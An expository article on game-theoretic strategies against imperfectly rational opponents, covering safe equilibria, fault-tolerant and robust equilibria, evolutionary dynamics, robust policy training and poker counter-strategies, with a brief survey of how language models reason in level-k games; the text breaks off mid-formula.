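# Agents built to withstand imperfectly rational opponents, and how they fare in populations

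## What an imperfectly rational opponent is, and how populations of strategies are studied

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, describes play among people or programs who all choose well, but real opponents and partners often choose badly. People misread a position or stop thinking after a step or two, programs handle some situations poorly, and attackers sometimes hurt themselves along with their target.

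A player is imperfectly rational if it does not reliably choose the action that is best for itself. Such a player may be boundedly rational or irrational. A boundedly rational player pursues its own payoff but has limited computation, foresight or accuracy, so its errors follow a pattern that an agent can learn and exploit. An irrational player may do anything, including harm itself, and if its behaviour has no pattern, an agent can only limit its own losses. Economists, computer scientists and biologists have studied both problems, as well as what happens when many strategies compete and the successful ones spread.

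### Safe or Risky

A game specifies the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing among the actions. A mixed strategy chooses at random, with a set probability for each action. In the following game, an agent and an opponent choose at the same time. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first, then the opponent's.

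| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Safe | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Agent plays Risky | 4, 1 | −10, 0 |

Left is better for the opponent whatever the agent does, so a rational opponent plays Left. Against Left, the agent earns most by playing Risky, so Risky is its best response. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The only one in this game is Risky and Left. A maximin strategy is one whose worst possible payoff is highest. Here it is Safe, which always brings at least 3, while Risky can bring −10. Mixing the two does not help, because playing Risky with probability p lowers the worst-case expected payoff to 3 − 13p.

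If the opponent plays Right with probability q, for whatever reason, Risky earns 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q on average and Safe earns 3. Risky is better only when q is below 1/14, about 7 per cent. Against an opponent who plays Left nine times in ten, Risky averages 2.6. Changing the −10 to −1,000 would leave Risky and Left as the only equilibrium, but Safe would then be the better choice at any error rate above 1 in 1,004.

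### What equilibrium play guarantees

Equilibrium and caution never conflict in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as in two-player poker. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, v. A maximin strategy earns its player at least v on average against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. In these games the maximin strategies are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) point out in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and alternates between the two seats will therefore at least tie in expectation.

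The guarantee is only a minimum, and it concerns averages, so an equilibrium poker player can still lose on a given night. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time. It averages exactly 0 against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a game-playing program, mentions in passing that in more complex games an opponent's mistakes can lower their payoff even against equilibrium play. But the equilibrium player does not seek out those mistakes.

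A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against an opponent who plays a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move with equal probability has one of 0.

Safe or Risky becomes a zero-sum game if the opponent receives the negative of the agent's payoff in every cell. The opponent's best response to Risky is then Right, the agent's equilibrium strategy becomes Safe, the value is 3, and Risky has an exploitability of 13. The guarantee holds in two-player zero-sum games because whatever hurts the agent most also benefits the opponent most, so a strategy designed for a rational opponent also protects against the worst one. In the original game, Right would hurt the agent badly and bring the opponent nothing, so the equilibrium strategy offers no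 protection against it.

In games that are not zero-sum, equilibrium play can fail even against a perfectly rational opponent, because the players may follow different equilibria whose strategies do not form an equilibrium together. Ganzfried and colleagues use the Battle of the Sexes as an example. A wife and a husband each choose opera or football. If both choose opera, she gets 3 and he gets 2; if both choose football, she gets 2 and he gets 3; if they choose differently, each gets 0. If she follows the opera equilibrium and he follows the football one, both play equilibrium strategies but get 0. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

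Requiring a three-player game to be zero-sum does not restore the guarantee, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no choices and receives the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. Ganzfried (2022) argues in *Safe Equilibrium* that outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy can earn arbitrarily little, while a maximin strategy is usually far too conservative.

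### Models of error

How much caution an agent needs depends on how its opponent goes wrong. The simplest assumption is a random tremble, a slip that replaces the intended action with another regardless of how much payoff this loses. Reinhard Selten used this idea to define trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that keeps only those equilibria whose strategies remain best responses as the chance of a slip shrinks towards zero. Risky and Left meets this condition because Risky is the best response at any error rate below 1/14. The refinement therefore doesn't help an agent who thinks its opponent slips one time in ten, which is above that threshold.

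Trembles ignore cost, and people seem to make cheap errors more often than expensive ones. Quantal response models this. In its usual logit form, as Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, define it, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff from a and the sum runs over all the player's actions b. The precision parameter λ sets how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows without limit its choice approaches a best response. If everyone responds in this way and holds correct beliefs about the others, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

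The opponent in Safe or Risky gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so it plays Right with probability 1/(1 + e^λ). Risky is the better choice only if that probability is below 1/14, which requires λ to exceed ln 13, about 2.56. With λ = 1 the opponent errs 27 per cent of the time and Risky averages 0.23, while with λ = 3 it errs just under 5 per cent and Risky averages 3.34.

The formula depends only on the opponent's own payoffs. An error that loses the opponent 1 is equally likely whether it loses the agent 14 or 1,000, so quantal opponents are dangerous when their small mistakes cause large losses for others. If Left gave the opponent a payoff of 5 instead of 1, a λ of about 0.51 would be enough to justify playing Risky. The value of λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, so restating them in cents instead of dollars requires dividing λ by 100 to describe the same behaviour.

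The level-k model limits the depth of a player's reasoning instead of its accuracy. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. The standard example is a game in which everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 guesses average 50, level 1 guesses 33 and level 2 guesses 22. The guesses keep falling at higher levels and approach the equilibrium, 0, but no finite level reaches it.

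Suppose, as is usual, that level-0 players in Safe or Risky choose at random. Every opponent from level 1 up plays Left, while level-0 opponents play Right half the time, so Safe is the better choice once more than one opponent in seven is at level 0. The agent's choice also depends on its own level. At level 1 it expects random play, under which Risky would average −3, so it chooses Safe. At level 2 it expects a level-1 opponent, who always plays Left, so it chooses Risky, and the extra step of reasoning leaves it more exposed to an opponent who plays Right.

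The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed in 2004, avoids this oddity. Each player best-responds to the mix of all lower levels, weighted by how common each level is. In the best-known version, levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so a share e^−τ of players is at level 0. At τ = 1.5, the value Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended, that share is 22 per cent, well above one in seven, so every agent at level 1 or above plays Safe.

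Both models depend heavily on what level 0 does. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) argues that a non-strategic player need not be thoughtless. If a level-0 opponent took the action with the higher payoff for itself, it would always play Left, and there would be no case for playing Safe.

An analyst who distrusts all these probabilities can assume only that the opponent's choice is near-optimal, meaning that it gives up at most ε compared with a best response. When this holds for every player, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. An opponent who plays Right with probability q gives up exactly q, so the assumption allows any q up to ε, and Risky is guaranteed to beat Safe only if ε is below 1/14. Unlike quantal response, near-optimality does not rank the permitted errors by likelihood, so a careful agent has to allow for the most harmful one.

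The last possibility is arbitrary behaviour, where q may be anything up to 1 and the cautious answer is the maximin strategy, Safe. Ganzfried observes that an opponent that looks irrational need not be stupid or crazy. It may have computed its equilibrium only approximately, be following a different one, or value the outcomes differently than the agent supposes. If the opponent actually gets 2 from Right, Right is its rational choice and the agent's payoff table is wrong. Ganzfried proposes the safe equilibrium, in which the opponent is rational with a chosen probability and may behave arbitrarily otherwise.

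### How people and language models err

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five behavioural models on ten published sets of experiments, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 human choices. They fitted each model on some of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the others. Nash equilibrium, even with a fitted rate of random error, predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the data sets. In 82 per cent of the games, people took actions that are not part of any equilibrium.

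Models with cost-sensitive errors alone beat models with limited depth alone on five data sets and lost to them on five others. Quantal level-k, which combines limited depth with quantal response, was the strongest of the five models overall. This is decent evidence that people have both weaknesses, at least when they play a two-player game for the first time. The fitted parameters are less reliable than the ranking. For the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, Wright and Leyton-Brown put τ between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended 1.5. That model does not allow for slips, so erratic choices can only be explained as level-0 play, which may account for part of the gap.

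Language models go wrong in other ways. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses in the guessing game cluster near 37, while frontier models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested in 2025 guessed around 18. The best reply to a human crowd averaging 37 is about 25, so those models lost by overestimating how far people reason. Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a repeated game where each of four players decides how much to put into a shared pot. People start by contributing about half their money and give less as the rounds pass. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size, and the models kept contributing even in a round that the instructions marked as the last.

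Newer models reason much more deeply when someone tells them who their opponent is. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on games in which nearly every depth of reasoning up to level 10 leads to a different action. In many other games, several depths lead to the same action. In Safe or Risky, for example, an opponent who plays Left might be at level 1 or level 9.

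Given a description of the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 per cent, mostly because it stopped one level short. Zhang and Sarkar then replaced the description with 30 of the opponent's past actions, drawn by quantal response. Even with the least noisy records, accuracy ranged from 80 to 91 per cent in one game down to 2.5 per cent or less in another. The models rarely had difficulty computing a best response, but they found it much harder to work out the opponent's depth from its play, which an agent outside the laboratory usually has to do.

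### One opponent, a fixed mix, a changing population

Doing well against imperfect opponents can mean several things. Against one fixed opponent, the standard is the best response. Against a fixed mix of opponents, it is the average payoff. Suppose that nine opponents in ten always play Left and the tenth always plays Right. Risky averages 2.6 and Safe earns 3, but an agent that could tell the two kinds apart beforehand would play Risky against the first and Safe against the second, averaging 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9. An opponent model, which is an estimate of how the other player chooses, can therefore raise the average payoff by as much as 0.9 over always playing Safe.

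A strategy's results against one mix of opponents may not hold against another. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments in which every entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and met every other entry once. The candidate with more trips to a state won it, and the candidate with more states won the match. The simplest entries spread their trips almost evenly, and entries at each further level of reasoning gave up one more state to win the rest. People who concentrated on five states and kept token visits to the other four scored 34 to 44 points above the even spreaders in all three tournaments, while conceding only one to three states brought no clear gain. Concentrating on four states or fewer brought an advantage of about 23 points when all the entrants were human, but that advantage had disappeared by the third tournament, where half the entries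 came from 2025 language models.

Ganzfried and colleagues also tested a strategy against a fixed mix of opponents. They entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a four-card deck, against ten programs from a class project. It finished first, with a score of 2.81 to the runner-up's 2.54. No theorem guaranteed this result, and another strategy might have won if the ten programs had been different.

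A strategy that does well against today's mix may still fail to spread, because the mix changes as players copy whatever succeeds. Evolutionary game theory, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the 1970s, studies this process. It asks for no reasoning from the players. As Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, explain, the copying may be biological reproduction or plain imitation. For a very large population the standard tool is the replicator equation,

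dx/dt = x(π − π̄),

where x is a strategy's share of the population, π its payoff and π̄ the population's average payoff. Shares grow when a strategy earns more than the average and shrink when it earns less.

The Hawk-Dove game illustrates the equation. Two animals compete for a resource. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 1 each, and two Hawks fight and get −1 each. If a share x of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a Dove earns 1 − x. With one-fifth Hawks, these payoffs are 1.4 and 0.8, the population average is 0.92, and the Hawks' share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1.4 − 0.92) = 0.096. With four-fifths Hawks, the payoffs are −0.4 and 0.2, and the Hawks' share shrinks. The population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, even though a Hawk wins every encounter with a Dove.

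A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers playing differently cannot displace it. If E(S, T) is what S earns against T, then S is stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). Playing Hawk half the time meets this definition. Hawks and Doves both earn 0.5 against this strategy, which is also what it earns against itself, so the second condition applies. The strategy earns −0.5 against Hawks, who earn −1 against each other, and 1.5 against Doves, who earn 1 against each other.

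Some populations never settle into a stable mix of strategies. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an introductory essay, gives the example of side-blotched lizards, which have three types of male. Each type beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so their numbers keep rising and falling in turn.

Safe or Risky has two roles, so it needs two populations. Let r be the share of agents who play Risky and q the share of opponents who play Right. Then r changes at the rate r(1 − r)(1 − 14q), and q changes at the rate −q(1 − q), since Left always earns 1 more than Right. If both shares start at one half, q = 1/(1 + e^t), which falls towards zero and passes 1/14 at time t = ln 13, about 2.56. Until then Safe spreads, and Risky drops from half the agents to about 0.2 per cent. Risky then recovers, is back at half by about t = 9.7, and eventually takes over.

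The outcome depends on whether selection acts on the opponents' errors. If the errors are noise that copying cannot remove, and their rate q stays at 10 per cent, then 1 − 14q stays at −0.4 and Safe wins permanently.

Risky's recovery also depends on an assumption in the equation, that the population is so large that no share ever reaches zero. Among 100 agents, 0.2 per cent is less than one individual, and a strategy that nobody plays has nobody to copy it from. The Moran process handles small populations. At each step it picks one member, with probability proportional to fitness, and puts a copy of it in the place of a member picked at random. Fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where w is the selection strength: at w = 0 payoffs have no influence, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. Without mutation, one strategy always takes over in the end. For a single newcomer whose fitness is R times that of the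 residents, the general formula in Traulsen and Hauert's review gives the probability of taking over a population of N as

(1 − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R^N).

If the newcomer is neither better nor worse, the probability is 1/N.

If opponents err a constant 5 per cent of the time, Risky earns 3.3 and Safe earns 3. At w = 1, one Risky agent among 99 Safe ones has a 9.1 per cent chance of taking over. That is nine times the neutral chance, yet the better strategy still dies out in ten cases out of eleven. At w = 0.1 the fitnesses are 1.23 and 1.20, and Risky's chance falls to 2.7 per cent. Weak selection also makes the worse strategy more likely to take over. A single Safe agent in a Risky population does so about once in 138,000 attempts at w = 1, and about once in 430 at w = 0.1. Whether a strategy for imperfect opponents spreads can thus depend on the selection strength, which the modeller picks in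 advance, although some models let it evolve.

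## Equilibrium concepts that allow for an irrational opponent

Several definitions of good play fall between Nash equilibrium, which assumes an opponent who never errs, and maximin, which guards against one who does nothing but harm. Some set a probability that the opponent is irrational, while others limit how many players are irrational or how much payoff they may lose through their errors.

### A stated probability of irrationality

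Ganzfried builds the probability into the equilibrium itself. In the two-player version of his safe equilibrium, player i is irrational with probability δi, and its strategy σi combines two parts:

σi = δi·τi + (1 − δi)·ρi

The rational part, ρi, is a best response to the other player's strategy. The irrational part, τi, is whatever gives the other player the lowest payoff. A pair of strategies is a safe equilibrium if both have this form. An agent working out its own play would normally set its own probability of being irrational to 0 and use a positive δ only for the opponent. Its strategy is a Nash equilibrium strategy when the opponent's δ is 0 and a maximin strategy when the opponent's δ is 1.

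An irrational opponent might do anything, but the definition considers only the most harmful action, because the agent does at least as well against any other.

In Safe or Risky, the rational part of the opponent always plays Left, and the irrational part plays Right whenever the agent might play Risky. δ therefore acts as the opponent's error rate, and the safe equilibrium strategy switches from Risky to Safe at the same threshold, 1/14. If irrational opponents in fact chose at random, they would play Right only half the time, and Risky would remain the better choice up to δ = 1/7, twice the threshold that the worst-case assumption gives.

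In larger games, a safe equilibrium strategy can lie between the Nash and maximin strategies. In one of Ganzfried's examples, a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The defender's Nash strategy is a safe equilibrium strategy until δ reaches 0.314, and the maximin strategy is one when δ is 0.569 or higher. Between those values, a safe equilibrium strategy is to guard the targets with probabilities of 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. Against the most harmful attack, the defender loses 3.06 on average with the Nash strategy, 1.77 with the intermediate one and 0.96 with the maximin strategy.

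The concept does not settle which equilibrium to play. Ganzfried also analyses Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0; if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1; if neither swerves, each gets −10. For δ up to 0.1, swerving with probability 0.9 is a safe equilibrium strategy. Always going straight is also one if the opponent swerves when rational, and always swerving is one if the opponent goes straight when rational. Two drivers who both choose safe equilibrium strategies will therefore still crash if each expects the other to swerve and goes straight.

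Every finite game has a safe equilibrium, whatever the probabilities. Ganzfried proves this for two players by treating the rational and hostile halves of each as separate players. The resulting four-player game has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's existence theorem, and rejoining the halves gives a safe equilibrium of the original game. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard when the probabilities are below 1, so it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Ganzfried's exact algorithm solved two-player games with 25 actions each in about four seconds on average, but took almost eight minutes on three-player games with only five actions each. An approximate method solved three-player games with 25 actions each in under two seconds, with some loss of accuracy.

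When there are several opponents, each has its own δ, and each hostile part takes everyone else's strategy as given. The definition therefore does not protect the agent against two opponents who coordinate an attack.

### A limit on the number of faulty players

Computer scientists who design networks often assume a limit on the number of failures instead of assigning failures probabilities. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) applies this approach to games. The players know each other's preferences and know that at most k of the n players are faulty, but they do not know how many are, which ones, or what the faulty players will do. A set of actions, one per player, is a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if each player's action remains a best response whatever any k of the others do, as long as the rest keep to theirs. With k = 0 this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1,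 every player needs an action that is best whatever all the others do. Safe or Risky has no 1-fault-tolerant equilibrium, because the agent's best choice depends on the opponent's.

Eliaz wanted to design rules that lead a group to a good outcome even if some members make mistakes. Good incentives alone don't guarantee this. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do, so truthful bidding is fault-tolerant for every k. But one faulty bidder who bids far too much can take the item from the person who values it most. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to stay acceptable when up to k players deviate.

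He proves that suitable rules exist if there are at least three players, k is below n/2 − 1, and the group's goal meets two conditions. First, an outcome must count as acceptable if all players but one rank it first. Second, when players' preferences change, an acceptable outcome may become unacceptable only if some group of more than k players had all ranked it at least as high as some alternative, and at least one of them now prefers that alternative.

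One of his mechanisms gives an indivisible good, such as an apartment, to the most deserving person, meaning the one who values it most. Each player would most like to have it, would next prefer that the most deserving person get it, and would rather nobody got it than someone undeserving. Suppose there are five players, one of whom may be faulty, and each names a recipient. Anyone named by four players gets the apartment. So does anyone named by three, unless the other two both name the same person and that person is neither of them. If the four non-faulty players name the most deserving person, the faulty one cannot change the result, and a non-faulty player cannot win the apartment by switching his vote.

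*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines an equilibrium that withstands both coalitions and arbitrary behaviour. A joint strategy is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating. It is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium combines the two, so a coalition of k cannot gain by deviating even while t other players behave arbitrarily. Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0.

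Immunity protects a player's payoff, while Eliaz's condition ensures only that the player has no reason to abandon the strategy. Truthful bidding in the auction is not even 1-immune, because one absurdly high bid deprives the rightful winner of the item. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a bargaining game in which everyone gets 2 if all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is resilient against coalitions of any size, but a single erratic person who leaves reduces everyone else's payoff to 0.

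Halpern points out that beyond the Nash case, (k, t)-robust equilibria are not guaranteed to exist. The game Safe or Risky has none with k = t = 1. Its only Nash equilibrium, Risky and Left, is not immune, because a switch to Right costs the agent 14. Safe and Left is immune, but the agent would gain by switching to Risky. Yu (2017) proves in *Does Nash Envy Immunity* that every finite two-player game has an immune pair of strategies, though not always one that is also a Nash equilibrium. Immunity alone is a poor guide to good play, since Risky and Right is also immune, but only because the opponent cannot hurt the agent further.

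*Fault tolerance in large games*, by Gradwohl and Reingold, proves that certain classes of large games are naturally fault-tolerant, including games where payoffs depend on how many players choose each action and not on who they are. Other large games can still have fragile equilibria. In bargaining, for example, adding players means there are more people who might leave.

Robust equilibria can also exist when the players have a mediator, a trusted party that collects messages and sends back advice. Abraham and colleagues show how players can often replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. Their main example is a secret split into shares, which the players must pool to read it. A player who wants to be the only one to read it has a reason to collect the others' shares and withhold its own. To deter this, the protocol runs in rounds. In each round, the shares encode the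 real secret with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and nobody can tell which until the shares have been collected. If a player withholds its share in a dummy round, the game ends and nobody learns the secret. If reading the secret together is worth 1, reading it alone 2 and never reading it 0, withholding is worth at most 2α on average, so it is no better than cooperating when α is one half or less.

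The method uses extra shares and an error-correcting code to handle players who send false values. Without cryptography, it works when 3(k + t) < n, where n is the number of players, k is the size of the coalition and t is the number of players who may behave arbitrarily. Ten players can therefore withstand a coalition of two and one arbitrary player. With cryptography, and if a very small gain from deviating is acceptable, 2t + k < n is enough, so the same ten can withstand a coalition of two and three arbitrary players.

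### Training a principal against bad responses

A government that sets taxes faces many people who react both to its rules and to each other. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, call such a rule-setter a principal. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its policy by trial and error to raise its reward. The aim is to choose the policy x₀ that achieves

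max over x₀ of [ min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x) ],

where u₀ is the principal's payoff and X(x₀) is the set of responses that the other agents might settle on.

For this set, Zhao and colleagues use approximate coarse correlated equilibria. In an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate, and none would gain on average by committing in advance to a single fixed action. In an approximate one, an agent could gain up to ε that way. They argue that a suitable ε covers agents who fall a little short of their best payoff, agents whose goals differ slightly from the principal's estimate, and agents who take the future into account.

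It is hard to find the response that is worst for the principal. Ten agents with seven actions each have 282 million joint actions, and one policy can leave them with infinitely many equilibria. Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. Even deciding whether any equilibrium is worse for the principal than the most favourable one can be NP-hard. Ordinary training simulates the agents until their behaviour settles, so the principal may come to rely on a response that happens to suit it.

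No-regret learning makes the search manageable in some games. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every past round. Several simple algorithms drive average regret towards zero, and when all agents use them, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues steer play towards an equilibrium that harms the principal by giving each simulated agent a weighted mixture of its own payoff and the negative of the principal's payoff. Their algorithm adjusts the weights to keep each agent's regret close to ε.

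A method of this kind is provably fast in smooth games, roughly those in which selfish play cannot be too much worse than the best coordinated play. The guarantee is loose. In linear congestion games, where the delay on each road rises in proportion to traffic, the method is guaranteed only 40 per cent of the worst equilibrium's value, minus a small error. The proof also does not cover the experiments, which replace the no-regret step with a standard deep-learning algorithm.

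In one experiment, a principal and three other agents played a randomly generated game with seven actions each. After ordinary training, the principal averaged 104 against the kind of agents it had trained with, and −232 against agents who cared as much about hurting it as about their own reward. With the new method and ε set at 50, it averaged 221 against the first kind and −53 against the second, although the training used only the original agents' goals. A principal trained directly against the hostile agents averaged −47 against them, only slightly better. The results varied considerably between runs, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the ten of each method's 20 runs that did best in a separate validation test.

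They then trained tax policies for a simulated economy in which agents work and trade, scoring each policy by equality multiplied by productivity. With the taxpayers used in training, the robust policy scored 375, 15 per cent more than having no taxes. The AI Economist, an earlier system trained without protection against bad responses, scored 386. With more risk-averse taxpayers, the AI Economist scored 123 and the robust policy scored 164, compared with 162 for an untaxed market.

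The paper says its policy matches or beats the alternatives throughout, but its results do not quite support that. The Saez formula, a rule from tax theory, scored 189 with those risk-averse taxpayers. Across all six kinds of taxpayer, neither the robust policy nor the Saez formula fell more than about 13 per cent below the best policy, while the AI Economist fell as much as 35 per cent below. Training against bad responses clearly made the learned policy more reliable, but the Saez formula was about as reliable in this economy.

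### Where the numbers come from

The main objection to all these concepts is that someone has to supply δ, k and t, or ε. Eliaz raises it himself, since his players must all know the same k. He replies that a planner can tell the group what k is, as an engineer would state a network's fault tolerance, and the group can decide whether it is enough. But overestimating the number of faulty players is not always cautious. A mechanism built for k faulty players may not work for k − 1, because the weaker condition can admit additional, unwanted equilibria.

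Some theorists try to justify equilibrium play with weaker assumptions about what players know. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, use two such assumptions. The actions a player might plausibly choose must all be best responses to the same belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible after the implausible actions are removed. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, the plausible actions are then exactly those that equilibrium strategies use, and neither player has to know that the other is rational. Each player must still be rational, and in other games the conditions may allow several solutions or none. In Safe or Risky, the conditions exclude Right because the opponent never gains by choosing it, so the player again chooses Risky.

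Ganzfried would take δ from prior beliefs or knowledge of the field, and suggests larger values where lives are at stake, as in driving or national security. Raising δ for that reason risks counting the danger twice, since the payoffs should already reflect how bad a crash is. A better defence of choosing δ this way is that it need not be precise. In Safe or Risky, an agent only has to know whether δ is above or below 1/14, and wrongly playing Risky can lose far more than wrongly playing Safe. Against a perfectly rational opponent, Safe earns 1 less than Risky. Risky earns 1.8 less than Safe when δ is 0.2, and 13 less against an opponent who always plays Right.

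One can also estimate the error rate from past play. If 41 randomly chosen opponents in a row play Left, an error rate of 1/14 or more is unlikely, since it would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Ganzfried suggests that, with enough data, one could replace the hostile part of the opponent with a model of how it actually errs, which extends a method from poker called restricted Nash response. Past play is a weaker guide if the opponents are changing, or if one of them is behaving well now in order to do harm later.

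An agent can also limit how much it relies on its estimate. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) illustrates this with matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The agent mixes the equilibrium strategy, which plays heads half the time, with its best response to what it believes about the opponent. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent believes the opponent plays heads 80 per cent of the time. A full best response earns an average of 0.6 per round if the belief is right, but can lose 1 per round if it is wrong. Giving the best response a weight of one half reduces the gain to 0.3 and the largest possible average loss to 0.5. Someone still has to choose the weight, but it only sets the largest average loss the agent is willing to risk, whereas δ is a claim about the opponent that could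 be false.

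## Poker and rock-paper-scissors: profiting from a weak opponent at limited risk

Mixing an equilibrium strategy with a best response limits how much an agent can lose, but other strategies with the same limit can earn more. Most methods for finding these strategies come from computer poker, where the goal is to win more from players who make mistakes than an equilibrium strategy would.

### Why neither extreme is enough

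In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) compared programs at two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet fixed amounts between stages. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so the programs play from strategies computed for a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical. Scores are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

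The group's approximate equilibrium program, CFR5, didn't lose to any of seven other programs. But it won only 93 per hand against a very weak program called A60, while a strategy designed to beat A60 won 2,170 per hand.

Equilibrium play wins little because it makes many of an opponent's options equally good. An equilibrium agent calls bets just often enough that, with certain weak hands, the opponent does equally well by bluffing or giving up. An opponent who bluffs far too often with those hands therefore loses nothing by it. To profit, the agent would have to call more often, but then an opponent who bets only strong hands could exploit it.

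A best response to an opponent model is at the other extreme. To build one, Johanson and colleagues typically had the opponent play 5 million hands against a program that called and raised at random. They counted how often the opponent chose each action in each situation and computed a best response to those frequencies. Each of the seven counter-strategies beat the program it targeted, but they mostly lost to the other programs. The counter-strategy for A60 lost 701 per hand to a program called A80 and 620 to CFR5. The six designed for other opponents all lost to A60, even though A60 was weak.

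Even a slightly outdated model of an opponent can considerably reduce winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the counter-strategy built for it won 106 per hand, while the one built for S1399 won only 75.

### The best use of a limited risk

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player seems to choose rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 25 per cent and scissors 25 per cent. Against this player, paper scores an average of 0.25 points per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. The best response is therefore to play paper every round, but that loses 1 point per round if the opponent actually plays only scissors.

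Suppose the agent will accept an exploitability of at most 0.1. It could play paper with probability 0.1 and otherwise choose each move with equal probability. It would then play rock 30 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 30 per cent, and earn 0.025 per round if its model of the opponent is right. It could instead start from equal probabilities and shift 0.1 from scissors to paper, which gives about 33, 43 and 23 per cent. If the model is right, this earns 0.05 per round, twice as much, with the same exploitability.

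The difference comes from how an opponent can exploit each strategy. Scissors beats paper and loses to rock, so an opponent who switches to scissors gains the agent's probability of playing paper minus its probability of playing rock. An opponent who switches to paper gains the probability of rock minus that of scissors. These gains are 0.1 and 0 under the simple mixture, which uses only half of the risk the agent is willing to take, and both are 0.1 under the second strategy. No strategy within the cap earns more, because the agent's profit is a quarter of the difference between its probabilities of paper and scissors, and that difference is the sum of the two gains.

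### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues found a way to compute such compromises in games as large as poker. Their example is an agent with a model of an old version of a program, whose designer has probably changed some of its play since. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the opponent's strategy from past play.
2. Choose a probability p that the opponent will follow this model, for example 0.75.
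3. Build a modified game that starts with a hidden random draw. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise it may play however it likes. The opponent sees the result of the draw and the agent does not.
4. Find a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. The agent's part of it is the restricted Nash response.

The free part of the opponent is more dangerous than an ordinary equilibrium player because it adjusts to the agent's attempts to exploit the model, as Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) explain in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*. A best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium strategy would therefore not be enough.

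Johanson and colleagues prove that this approach uses risk efficiently. Let σ be a restricted Nash response with exploitability ε, and let v be the value of the original game. In the modified game, σ earns

p·u(σ, model) + (1 − p)(v − ε),

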